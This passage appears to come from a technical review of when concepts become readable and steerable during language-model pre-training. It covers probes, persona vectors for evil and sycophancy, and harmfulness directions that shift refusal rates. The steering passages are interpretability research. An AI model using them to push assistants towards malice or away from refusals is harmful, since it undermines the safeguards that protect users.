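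*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a similar delay between a probe's success and the model's correct answers, and does include an untrained baseline. Its researchers injected vectors into a model with 32 billion weights and tested whether a probe, and the model itself, could identify where the injection was. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pre-training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The probe scored 37.2% on the untrained network, so some of its early accuracy, but far from all of it, could have come without training.

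### The pre-registered verdict

Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the results, which were inconclusive for both main hypotheses. One analysis tested whether onset shifts steadily with model size. The estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.87, so the shift could be in either direction.

The other test looked for a consistent trend over training and took a majority vote among the six model sizes. Three sizes showed a trend in the same direction and three showed none. The trend in the 2.8-billion-parameter model counted only because the upper end of its interval was below zero by less than a hundred-billionth. The result of both tests was "indeterminate". On Xun's index of development, about 35% of the task-level results moved backwards over training.

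The claim that concepts become readable before they become causal describes the results, but it is not a hypothesis that passed its test. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases suitable for the ordering analysis. But the probes were already performing near their maximum at the first checkpoint, so the analysis could not have shown causal influence coming first.

A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 found the same pattern in a weaker form. The paper scores this replication as "weak", the highest score Xun's rules allowed for a replication with fewer than three sizes.

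### How much the steering result shows

If steering along a probe direction were no different from a random edit, z_e would still fall outside −2 to 2 about 4.6% of the time, or in about two of 48 cases. Xun found five such cases. If the cases were independent, five or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that steering differs from a random edit.

Four of the five values are negative, meaning that a push towards the answer lowered its margin, and all four come from steps 1,000 and 2,000. All 12 values at those two steps are negative, with an average of −1.4. Twelve independent values with random signs would all be negative only about once in 4,000 tries. The pattern was noticed only in hindsight, and neighbouring checkpoints of one model aren't independent, but a real early reversal still seems likely. From step 4,000 onward the average is +0.27,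 which is not clearly different from zero. The one large positive value, +2.49 in the 12-billion model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

The edits were probably very small compared with the activations, though Xun reports neither the length of the activations nor the other strengths tested. The probe direction has length 1. If a typical number in the residual stream of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had a size of 1, the whole vector would have a length of √4,096 = 64, and the edit would be 1.6% of that. By comparison, most of the persona vectors in OLMo 3 were 50% of the typical length.

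Relative size matters because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(Norm(h_(ℓ−1)))

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is the layer's own computation. There are two reasons to expect long activations in Pythia's later checkpoints. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured activations in Pythia and GPT-J, another older model, and found them 5 to 20 times as long as in Llama. In other models, *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) found that layer outputs grow during training.

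The measured effects were also tiny. With λ = 1, no edit along a probe direction changed the margin by more than 0.016 on average. Xun answers that the effects stayed flat at every strength tested, but without knowing those strengths, we can't tell whether they came near the range that worked in OLMo 3.

Small edits still don't explain why the probe directions did no better than random ones. For a small enough edit, the effect is proportional to its length, so halving the length halves both e and σ_null and leaves z_e the same. In a residual stream with d numbers,

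z_e ≈ √d · cos(ŵ, g)

where g is the direction that raises the average margin fastest. The 12-billion model has d = 5,120, so a z_e between −2 and 2 means that the cosine is between about −0.028 and 0.028. The probe direction is then almost perpendicular to the one that would change the answer. Rounding could weaken this argument, because 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for running these models, spaces numbers between 8 and 16 about 0.008 apart. That is half the largest effect Xun measured.

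**Growth along the probe direction.** Xun proposes that later layers make less and less use of the probe direction. The typical size of the activations along it grew by a factor of 2 to 57 during training, depending on the model. At the final checkpoint, the steering effect was at most about 0.11% of that size in the three largest models. This percentage is a change in logits divided by a length in activation space, so it has no natural scale, and it falls whenever activations in general get longer. To show that the probe direction takes up a growing share of the residual stream, one would have to divide the size along that direction by the length of the whole activation.

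In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size along the probe direction rose from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. An edit of length 1 was therefore almost half the typical size by the end, yet it changed the margin by only about 0.002. This suggests that the model made little use of this direction.

**Tasks and layers.** All four task families are narrow contrasts in answer format, so they provide little evidence about concepts like anger or malice. Because each z_e combines all four families, weak results in some could hide successful steering in another. Xun also edited only one layer at a time, the one chosen for its probe.

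### Whether probe directions are a fair test of steering

Recent work on finished models suggests that ordinary probe directions are poor substitutes for difference-of-means vectors. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They counted a concept as expressed to the extent that the model gave probability to tokens associated with it. For a small push v, the change in that probability is approximately

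σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · corr_p(r, Jv)

Here J maps a small change in the activation to the resulting change in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The subscript p means that the standard deviations and the correlation are weighted by the model's probabilities.

Capacity, σ_p(Jv), is how much the push changes the model's preferences among tokens at all. In the two-number example it is zero along x₁. Alignment, the correlation, is high when the push favours the concept's tokens over others. Responsiveness, σ_p(r), depends only on the total probability q that the concept's tokens already have, since

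σ_p(r) = √(q(1 − q))

If q is 0.1, responsiveness is 0.3, but if q is 0.001, it is only 0.03, so the same push would have about a tenth of the effect. An early checkpoint that gives angry words very little probability could therefore be hard to steer, even with a good anger direction. But this can't explain Xun's result, because the margin there is a difference between logits, not probabilities.

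In the experiments, low capacity reduced the effect of difference-of-means vectors by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it represents. The directions that best promoted a concept also differed between contexts, with cosine similarities mostly below 0.2, so a single fixed vector will align well in some sentences and badly in others.

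Only a small part of the activation space, equivalent to roughly 1% of its dimensions, had high capacity. Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions, while probe directions had only 38% more. Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes". After every training update, they projected the probe onto a set of up to 128 high-capacity directions, so it could not use the rest of the activation space.

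These probes classified texts slightly less accurately, with a median of 90.4% instead of 93.8%, but they steered the models much better. A score combining expression of the concept with fluency rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. In many cases the probes steered about as well as the difference of means. Ordinary probes thus seem to put much of their weight on directions that help with classification but hardly affect the output, as the probe in the example did with x₁.

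Xun's experiment therefore doesn't test whether a difference-of-means vector would have worked at the same checkpoints. Some evidence suggests it would have, at least at the end of training. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa used difference-of-means vectors on 23 simple concepts in finished Pythia models and counted 5 as steerable in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The effects were modest, with steering raising the probability of the target token by an average of 1.1 percentage points in the smaller model and 3.7 in the larger.

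Steering with a difference of means can fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, including probe weights and a difference of means. All seven could change the output, but none changed it as intended, although the evaluations were small. A concept may also occupy several dimensions, so *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends editing several directions together when editing one has no effect. In one of its models, even editing 16 directions had no selective effect, and the paper suggests that the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

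### Running the model on part of its activations

A researcher can also remove most of an activation, rather than add a direction to it, and check whether the model's predictions stay the same. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, did this for seven models at eight checkpoints each. Three were Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights, and one was OLMo with 1 billion. The others were two EuroBERT models and the French ModernCamemBERT, all of which fill in missing words.

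The researchers first broke the activations down into a set of directions, using four standard methods in turn. They then rebuilt each activation as

ĥ = b + Σ_i z_i u_i v_i

where v_i is a direction, u_i is its activity on the text in question, b is a constant, and z_i is a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). They fitted the gates by minimising

loss = damage + 0.001 · Σ_i z_i

so each open gate has a small cost. Finally, they put ĥ in place of the original activation and ran the rest of the model on new texts.

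The result depended heavily on the definition of damage. Damage could mean the error in rebuilding the activation, the change in the model's actual prediction, or the change in the prediction made when a fitted linear map connects the layer directly to the model's output stage. The table gives medians over the seven models. Changes in prediction are given as the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a share of the model's original loss. A rebuilding error of 1 equals the error from replacing every activation with the average.

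| What the gates preserve | Directions kept | Change in predictions | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| The prediction through a direct linear map | 83.4% | 1.4% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The model's actual prediction | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.96 |

With 6.6% of the directions, the rebuilt activation was barely closer to the original than the average would have been, yet the model predicted almost as well as before. To a close approximation, an error Δ in the activation changes the predictions by

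KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ G Δ

where G measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. It is the same quantity that determines capacity, since σ_p(Jv)² = vᵀGv. Large errors therefore do little harm if they lie in directions where G is small. In the two-number example, replacing x₁ with its average would give a rebuilding error but leave the margin unchanged.

A model may need more directions than the 6.6% figure implies. The edited activations came from the MLP, one of the two main parts of a transformer layer. The model adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so the edit did not affect anything already in the stream. In OLMo, the gates kept only 0.6% of the directions, and in 21% of cases no gate stayed more than half open. Very few directions could carry the prediction, or the model could just be able to do without most of what one MLP adds. Replacing the whole MLP output with its average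 and measuring how much the predictions worsen would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Bernas and colleagues also can't say when a particular concept became sufficient. The directions have no names and may not correspond to concepts a person would recognise, and the researchers fitted new ones at each checkpoint without matching them to the old ones. They state that they did not look for the first checkpoint at which a concept passes a threshold. In the Pythia models and OLMo, the rebuilt activations tended to change the predictions more at later checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 1.00 between checkpoint and the size of the change. In the smaller EuroBERT model, they tended to change the predictions less at later checkpoints.

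### Delay over layers

Within a single forward pass of a trained model, information can also become readable several layers before it becomes useful for steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa calls one such delay a "crystallization gap". The term describes a gap between layers, not onset or settling during pre-training.

To measure the gap, Billa applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer of a 26-layer Gemma model and checked whether the top token was the right answer. He then repeated this after a small trained network had adjusted the activations. The gap is the number of layers between the point where the adjusted activations give more than 50% correct answers and the point where the unadjusted ones give more than 10%.

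| Task | Example | Adjusted, above 50% | Unadjusted, above 10% | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | layer 1 | layer 19 | 18 |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | layer 7 | layer 22 | 15 |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | layer 11 | layer 21 | 10 |
| Word change | "The opposite of hot is" | layer 19 | layer 18 | −1 |
| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | layer 20 | layer 17 | −3 |

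The gap would be longer in some cases if both thresholds were 50%. For arithmetic it would grow by one layer, and for geography the unadjusted activations never reach 50%.

Billa interprets a long gap as a sign that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly in the earlier layers. But a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, even though steering in the early layers had no effect. The gap may therefore have less to do with nonlinearity than with whether the information lies along directions that the output step can use.

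The best layer for a probe can be a bad place to steer. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They scaled each edit to 12% of the activation's length. In one model, the probe worked best at the last of 28 layers. Steering towards joy there raised the score for joy by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

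The paper describes this as a 26-fold difference, but that figure compares four edits with one. A single edit at layer 18 raised the score by 0.15, about seven times as much as at the last layer, and the confidence interval for that increase just included zero. The last layer is also an extreme case because no layers follow it. The best place to steer was similar in all three models, roughly between half and three-quarters of the way through the network, whereas the best layer for a probe varied widely.

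In studies that compare checkpoints, steering only at the layer with the best probe can make a concept seem to start steering the model later in training, when it actually does so at a later layer. Xun's choice of layer could have had this effect. Because AUROC was close to 1 in every model, that choice may also have depended on very small differences between probes.

A direction with a strong effect can even be hard to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, changing the middle-layer activations for those objects altered the count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for the same parts of the image, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

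## Moving steering vectors between earlier and later checkpoints

When a steering vector taken from a checkpoint fails to steer that checkpoint, the problem could be the vector or the later layers that process it. Applying the vector to another checkpoint can help show which, because this changes the layers while keeping the vector fixed. Forward transfer applies a vector to a later checkpoint than the one it came from, and backward transfer applies it to an earlier one.

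An early study of honesty computed a new steering vector every 1,200 iterations of fine-tuning, up to iteration 10,800. It applied each vector immediately, apparently to the checkpoint it came from, so it compared checkpoints without moving vectors between them.

### From a trained model back to an earlier one

Backward transfer has an advantage for dating when concepts form. The finished model writes fluently, so it can provide a clean vector for testing checkpoints too early to provide their own, such as the OLMo 3 checkpoints at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens. But no published study seems to have applied a finished model's concept vector to a series of earlier pre-training checkpoints. The closest tests move vectors from a post-trained model to the base model it came from.

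*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier work verified this kind of transfer for refusal. Base models already refuse some harmful instructions, and the refusal direction from the post-trained model also worked on the base models.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures caving, in which a model gives way to a cue in the prompt, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The researchers ran prompts without cues through the base model and a fine-tuned version, subtracted the base model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's, and added the difference to the base model. Caving rose from 0.18 to 0.87 when they added this vector at layer 12, and to 0.88 at layer 14. Adding a random vector of about the same length gave 0.18 and 0.17. They tested the vector on 120 items they had not used to compute it, but 45 of these shared an underlying prompt with an item they had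 used.

The effect did not require fine-tuning. The researchers put eight turns of ordinary dialogue before each prompt and computed a vector from the resulting change in the base model's activations. Adding this vector raised caving to 0.53 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. The base model could therefore already cave, and making it process a prompt as part of a conversation was enough to bring out much of the behaviour. Because the base model is the end product of pre-training, the result doesn't show when during pre-training this became possible.

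### Final output weights on early checkpoints

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from within pre-training, based on the output weights of Pythia. These weights contain one vector w for each vocabulary token, and the token's logit is h · w, where h is the last layer's activation after rescaling. Each w is therefore a direction in activation space.

The researchers trained a sparse dictionary on the final output weights of the 160-million-parameter model and used it to rebuild the weights of earlier checkpoints. The dictionary fitted the final weights but failed on the early ones, so its directions don't describe the early weights well. The experiment didn't test steering, and a few of the directions could still work on early checkpoints even though the dictionary failed overall.

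Dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint explained between 73% and 82% of the variation in the weights. But they used an average of 925 to 1,150 features per token to rebuild vectors of only 768 numbers, which is probably enough to fit even random weights. The fit is therefore weak evidence that early checkpoints contain concepts, or that their weights have as much structure as later ones but in different directions.

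A more specific test takes an activation h_t from an early checkpoint t and scores it with the output weights of a later checkpoint s:

m = h_t · (w_s(correct) − w_s(wrong))

The value m is positive when the weights favour the correct token. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training, the checkpoint's own weights favoured the right verb after 80.0% of prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". The final weights did so after 92.5%. For the difference between singular and plural, the direction from the end of training therefore fitted these early activations better than the checkpoint's own direction did.

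For next-token prediction in general, directions did not carry over as far between checkpoints. Output weights from step 1,000 lowered the prediction loss on step-256 activations by an average of 1.50 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), but the effect varied widely between languages. On English text, which made up only 2.3% of the test tokens, the same weights raised the loss by 0.73 nats. In each of nine languages, step-256 and step-512 activations worked best with weights from an intermediate checkpoint and worse with the final ones. Activations from step 1,000 onwards worked best with their own weights or those of the next checkpoint.

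### What a failed transfer can mean

If a researcher adds the finished model's anger vector to an early checkpoint and the text gets no angrier, the checkpoint may not represent anger yet, or it may represent it in a different direction. It may also represent anger in the same direction as the finished model but not use it in later layers.

He and colleagues found that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model contained information at step 512 that it could not yet use. A probe on the last layer distinguished singular from plural subjects with 93% accuracy, compared with 60% in the untrained network. The model's own output weights scored 50%, which is chance, and the best weights from any intermediate checkpoint scored 49%. By step 2,000, the model's own weights scored 100%.

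If the probe's direction is perpendicular to the difference between the two verbs' output vectors, pushing along it would not affect which verb the model chooses. But a score of 50% could also come from a checkpoint that always prefers the same verb. In that case, a push might narrow the gap between the two verbs without changing the choice, and a test that counted only choices would miss that effect.

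The delay depends partly on the learning rate of the output weights. He and colleagues trained three models with 31 million weights that differed only in this rate. The gap between the probe and the model's predictions closed by step 1,024 with the normal rate or four times that rate, and by step 2,048 with a quarter of it. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. Each setting had only one run, and the probe predicted how common the next token was, which is far simpler than anger. Still, the experiment shows that when information starts to affect the output can change without much effect on the finished model.

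Several tests together could separate the explanations for a failed transfer. The table gives the ideal pattern for each one.

| Test at the early checkpoint | Concept absent | Concept in another direction | Concept present but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, with controls for wording | fails | works | works |
| Steering with the checkpoint's own vector | fails | works | fails |
| Steering with the finished model's vector | fails | fails | fails |
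| Steering with the finished model's vector after mapping | fails | works | fails |

The checkpoint's own vector can also fail because it is noisy. The mapped vector helps check for this because its contrast between angry and calm text comes from the finished model.

Testing every source checkpoint on every target would give more information than any single transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) did this for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. It approximated the amount of transfer from teacher checkpoint t to student checkpoint s as

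M_ts ≈ a_t · b_s

where a_t depends only on the teacher and b_s only on the student. With an extra term for how close the two checkpoints are, the model explained about 94–95% of the variation in held-out cases in three of the four training runs.

For steering, a_t would measure the quality of the vector and b_s how easily the target can be steered. Suppose an early checkpoint's vector has an effect of 4 points on that checkpoint, and the final checkpoint's vector has an effect of 25 points on the final checkpoint. Under the product rule, the effects of the two transfers between them must multiply to 4 × 25 = 100. Effects of 10 points each way would fit. Effects of 3 points each way would multiply to only 9, so the vectors would work worse away from their own checkpoints, and the direction would probably have changed.

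### Mapping directions between checkpoints

If a concept has only changed direction, a researcher can try to translate the vector. The method is to run the same neutral text through the early checkpoint t and the final checkpoint T, then fit a matrix A and a constant b that minimise

Σ_x ‖h_t(x) − A h_T(x) − b‖²

where h_t(x) and h_T(x) are the activations for the same token x. The translated vector is A v_T. The constant drops out because v_T is a difference between two activations.

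In two dimensions, suppose that anger is (1, 0) in the finished model and that the early checkpoint has the same representation turned by 90 degrees, so that anger there is (0, 1). The finished model's vector is then perpendicular to the one that would work. The fitted matrix would be

A = [0 −1; 1 0]

which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1).

Neutral text keeps the labels "angry" and "calm" out of the fitting, but it must still vary along the anger direction, or the data won't determine what A does to that direction. A broad sample of web text is therefore better than text with all the emotion removed. With 4,096 numbers per token, A has almost 17 million entries, and the fit needs more than 4,096 tokens just to have a unique solution.

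A map could also produce a false positive. Even an untrained network's activations identify the current token, so the map A might turn the anger direction into a weighted sum of the token vectors for words such as "furious". Fitting another map to step 0 and using the mapped direction as a probe there would show how much of the success could come from words alone.

He and colleagues found that a map can fit a whole set of weights as well as possible and still lose the direction of interest. When they rotated the final output weights to match the step-1,000 weights as closely as possible, the score on the agreement task fell from 92.5% to 56.6%. A map fitted to activations instead of output weights might do better, but it needs to be tested on the concept itself before anyone relies on it.

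Bernas and colleagues fitted maps forward from an earlier checkpoint to the final one for their seven models. They mapped the activity of directions found in the earlier checkpoint's activations onto the final checkpoint's directions, then ran the final model on the rebuilt activations. Predictions changed by 9.3% of the original loss, compared with 2.0% when they rebuilt activations from the same checkpoint's directions to preserve its predictions. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points instead of 0.8. The rebuilding error was 1.01, so the mapped activations were no closer to the real activations than the average of the real activations would have been.

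The predictions therefore held up fairly well even though the map recovered almost none of the activation. As in the same-checkpoint tests, the model may not need much of what one MLP adds. The researchers also fitted the map to the relative activity of the directions, which may help explain the large error. Their result is little evidence either way on whether a linear map could transfer a steering vector between checkpoints.

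### Early persona vectors in the finished OLMo 3

The evidence for forward transfer is better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a persona vector from every OLMo 3 checkpoint where this was possible and applied each vector to the final base model and three post-trained versions. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

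Their scaling rule uses the target's activation length, so an early vector did not lose strength because activations were shorter at its source.

Steering vectors from checkpoints in the first 100 billion tokens of pre-training steered both the final base model and the finished assistant, though later vectors tended to work better. DPO weakened the effects most, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further. Supervised fine-tuning had mixed effects, and steering towards evil appeared to work better after it.

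The paper suggests that evil became easier to steer because vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain a rise if each vector had been extracted from the model it steered, but the researchers used the same base-model vectors on every model. A change in the target model or in the prompts is a more likely cause. The prompts differed because the researchers gave the post-trained models their usual chat format but had the base model continue plain text.

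The results show that later layers still respond to directions from very early in training. The paper also concludes that post-training inherits the direction instead of rebuilding it. That is plausible, but a model could respond to an old direction while mainly using a new one.

A useful control would be to compute a vector from prepared stories in an untrained network and test whether it steers the finished model. It might, because the harmfulness direction from step 0 eventually separated prompts at later checkpoints. If it did, successful transfer would not show that the source checkpoint had learned the trait.

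### The exception for evil in Apertus

Most of the pattern also held in Apertus, where vectors from early checkpoints steered the post-trained model and later vectors tended to steer it better. Effects on the post-trained model were generally larger than in OLMo 3. But vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens, 87% of the way through the run, had almost no effect on the post-trained Apertus model. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy from the same period mostly kept more of their effect.

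The Apertus base model could already be steered towards evil with its own vector at 210 billion tokens, so a missing concept can't explain this result. A forward-transfer test alone would have dated the concept to about 60 times as many tokens. Resistance to evil from post-training isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the later vectors worked better on the same target model. The change in steering strength at 4.2 trillion tokens came too early to explain the result.

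The remaining explanation is that the direction changed in a way that altered its effect on the post-trained model. Yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the Apertus vectors drifted less overall than the OLMo 3 vectors, as expected given that the first Apertus checkpoint is already 210 billion tokens into training. Perhaps post-training suppressed the model's response to most directions that promote evil, but only partly suppressed its response to a late one. Applying the early and late vectors to Apertus after each stage of post-training would test this, if those versions were available.

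### Steering with a vector at a cosine of 0.3

The earliest persona vectors in OLMo 3 had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which makes their success look surprising. If f is the final vector scaled to length 1, an early vector u of the same length can be written as

u = 0.3 f + 0.954 w

where w has length 1 and is perpendicular to f. About 30% of the early vector's length lies along the final direction and 95% lies across it. The shares add up to more than 100% because it is their squares that sum to one: 0.09 + 0.91 = 1.

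If only the part along f affects the trait, a push with the early vector at half the typical activation length does the same as a push with the final vector at 15% of that length. The part across f is then wasted and may damage the text. But w may also promote the trait. For a small push, the effect is proportional to

0.3 (g · f) + 0.954 (g · w)

where g is the direction that raises the trait score fastest. If g · f is 0.10, the part along f contributes 0.030. A value of only 0.05 for g · w would add 0.048, so most of the early vector's effect would come from the part that the cosine ignores. Splitting an early vector into these two parts and steering with each of them separately would show which one does the work.

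Some evidence suggests that a trait has several effective directions. In OLMo 3, the evil vectors from the three story formats had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet all three increased the evil score when Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested them on dialogues. The vector from narratives raised the score by 25.5 points, the one from descriptions by 21.5, and the one from dialogues by 18.8. The scores varied widely between replies, so this order may not be reliable.

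The 0.3 is also weaker evidence of change during training because each checkpoint generated its own stories, so an early and a late vector differ partly because the stories differ. The researchers labelled the kinds of evil in these texts and found that sadism, meaning harm done for pleasure, became more common early in training. In the sycophantic texts, failing to address a problem directly became less common. Apertus showed the same rise in sadism but not the decline in indirectness. Computing vectors from one fixed set of stories at every checkpoint would remove this source of change.

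A cosine of 0.3 is still far from what unrelated directions would give if activations were spread evenly. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by about

1/√d

OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. A value of 0.3 is about 19 times that.

Real activations are not evenly spread, so their effective number of dimensions is smaller. If it were 25, the cosine similarity between random vectors would typically be about 1/√25 = 0.2 in size, and 0.3 would be unremarkable. A fairer test would be whether the early evil vector is closer to the final evil vector than to the final vectors for humour and sycophancy. Impoliteness would be a harder comparison, since the impoliteness and evil vectors changed in parallel during training.

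### Harmfulness directions in the finished OLMo 3

The harmfulness study used the same 7-billion-parameter model and found that forward transfer began much later in training. Its researchers took directions from six checkpoints across training and added them to the post-trained assistant with coefficients from −2 to 2. A positive coefficient pushes the model's activations towards those for harmful prompts. They measured how often the assistant refused to answer a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, it refused about 31% of them.

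Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the output incoherent. The researchers suspected that these vectors were too long, but scaling them to the activations did not give reliable control either. From about step 100,000 (roughly 420 billion tokens) onward, weak steering changed the refusal rate predictably without making too much of the output incoherent. Directions from post-trained checkpoints worked much better.

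Step 100,000 is a loose upper limit on when the first usable steering direction formed, because the researchers took vectors from only six checkpoints. Their comparison of harm categories used step 0, step 100,000 and four later checkpoints. If they used the same six for steering, the only source before step 100,000 was an untrained network, and the direction could have formed at almost any point between step 0 and step 100,000.

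The persona and harmfulness studies also differ in how they obtained their vectors and judged the results.

| | Persona vectors | Harmfulness directions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of activations | stories the checkpoint writes | requests the checkpoint reads |
| Contrast | a trait and its opposite | prompts from two separate collections |
| Layer | 16 or 20 | 15 |
| Strength | 0.3 or 0.5 of the target's typical activation length | coefficients up to 2 in size, with and without scaling to the activations |
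| Outcome | how strongly the text shows the trait | how often the assistant refuses |
| Earliest sources that work | under 100 billion tokens | about 420 billion tokens |

Steering towards evil makes the text more malicious, while steering towards harmful prompts makes the assistant refuse more often. In effect, the harmfulness direction makes the assistant treat a question as dangerous, and post-training has taught it to refuse dangerous questions. Pre-training does much less to link danger with refusal, so an early harmfulness direction might represent harm reasonably well without controlling refusal. The researchers recognise that harmfulness and refusal are different and use refusal only as a proxy for harmfulness.

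A harmfulness direction extracted from an early checkpoint may mostly reflect the difference in wording between BeaverTails and Alpaca. Adding it to a finished assistant could easily disrupt the text without affecting refusal. Persona vectors are less likely to reflect differences in wording, because both kinds of story have the same character and opening situations.

If a scaled coefficient of 1 means that the added vector is as long as the activation itself, the weakest steering in the harmfulness test was twice as strong as the strongest steering used for personas in OLMo 3. The directions from early checkpoints might have been less disruptive at half that strength. Testing harmfulness and persona vectors at the same layer and strength, and scoring both for malicious content and refusal, would show how much of the difference in their dates remains.

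Negative steering lowered the refusal rate only modestly, while positive steering sometimes raised it to nearly 100%. This is partly because the rate started at 31%, so it could rise by 69 percentage points but fall by only 31. The researchers' explanation is that harmfulness is only one cause of refusal, so removing it is not enough to stop the assistant refusing.

### When the whole activation space changes

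The researchers studying harmfulness also measured the cosine similarity between each direction at one checkpoint and the same direction at every other checkpoint. The similarities formed three blocks: early and middle pre-training, late pre-training, and post-training. Directions changed gradually within a block and more sharply between blocks, with the largest change between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model. Uneven spacing between checkpoints could make some of these boundaries look sharper than they are, although the boundaries within pre-training did not fall where the spacing changed.

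All the harm categories showed nearly the same pattern. Each category's similarity to harm in general changed sharply by about step 1,000, then stayed almost level for the rest of pre-training, even while the directions kept moving. A rotation of the whole activation space would have this effect. If every vector turns by 72.5 degrees in the same plane, each has a cosine of 0.3 with its original direction, but two vectors that were 60 degrees apart stay 60 degrees apart. A steering vector from an earlier checkpoint would then fit a later one badly even though the concepts had not changed, and one map could correct all the vectors. The researchers leave open whether such a map exists.

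All the categories share a difference between BeaverTails and Alpaca, which could explain some of this, as it could for the AUROC curves. The persona vectors fit a single rotation less well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted all the vectors in two dimensions, and the sycophancy vectors stayed near their starting point while the others moved further, though such a plot can distort distances between 4,096-dimensional vectors.

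The output weights also go through a period of rapid change. He et al. measured six kinds of change in Pythia's weights, such as how far the dictionary's directions rotated. In all three model sizes, these changes coincided between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. This period includes step 1,000, where Ge et al. found a turning point in Pythia's internal features.

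Over the same period, the output weights began to group words by meaning. A probe for 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, had a median accuracy of 50% on the untrained weights of the 160-million-parameter model and 87% on the final weights. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. In control tests, word frequency, length and similar properties did not account for the rise.

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the corresponding period came 1–3% of the way through the main stage of pre-training, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). If OLMo 3 follows a similar course, its first persona vectors, taken at 0.22%, come from before the output weights reorganised. Since those vectors still work in the finished model, some directions would then have persisted through the reorganisation.

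### A vector that works only in a later model

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often write "Wait" and go back over what they have just written, which is known as backtracking. A study of backtracking computed a steering vector from the activations of a base model. Adding the vector to the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not.

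Steering the base model alone with its own vector would have suggested that the direction was missing or wrong. Forward transfer showed that the base model had the direction before it could use it for backtracking. The researchers think the direction represents a precursor to backtracking that the base model already tracks, and that fine-tuning connects this precursor to the new behaviour. The precursor could be a sense that the last step may be mistaken.

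This can happen in the earlier two-number example, where a push along x₁ starts to work once the later layers use x₁. The study's base model had finished pre-training, so the result doesn't show whether this also happens between two pre-training checkpoints.

CrystalCoder would be a good model to test this on. Its own anger vectors had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training. Adding the vectors from before that point to the final checkpoint would help show whether the vectors were poor or the later layers could not yet respond to them.

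## How often a concept appears in the pre-training data

A model that trains on a mixture of text and code, such as CrystalCoder, probably needs more tokens than a web-text model to train on the same number of angry sentences. The size of the difference depends on how often the concept occurs. If a concept has frequency f per token, the expected number of exposures after T tokens is

n = f · T

A concept that occurs once per million tokens has appeared 12,000 times after 12 billion tokens of pre-training, which is roughly when the first persona vectors worked in OLMo 3. Rarer concepts have appeared far fewer times by the same checkpoint.

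| Frequency | After 12 billion tokens | After 300 billion (all of Pythia) | After 5.93 trillion (OLMo 3, stage 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million tokens | 12,000 | 300,000 | 5.9 million |
| 1 per 100 million | 120 | 3,000 | 59,300 |
| 1 per 10 billion | about 1 | 30 | 593 |

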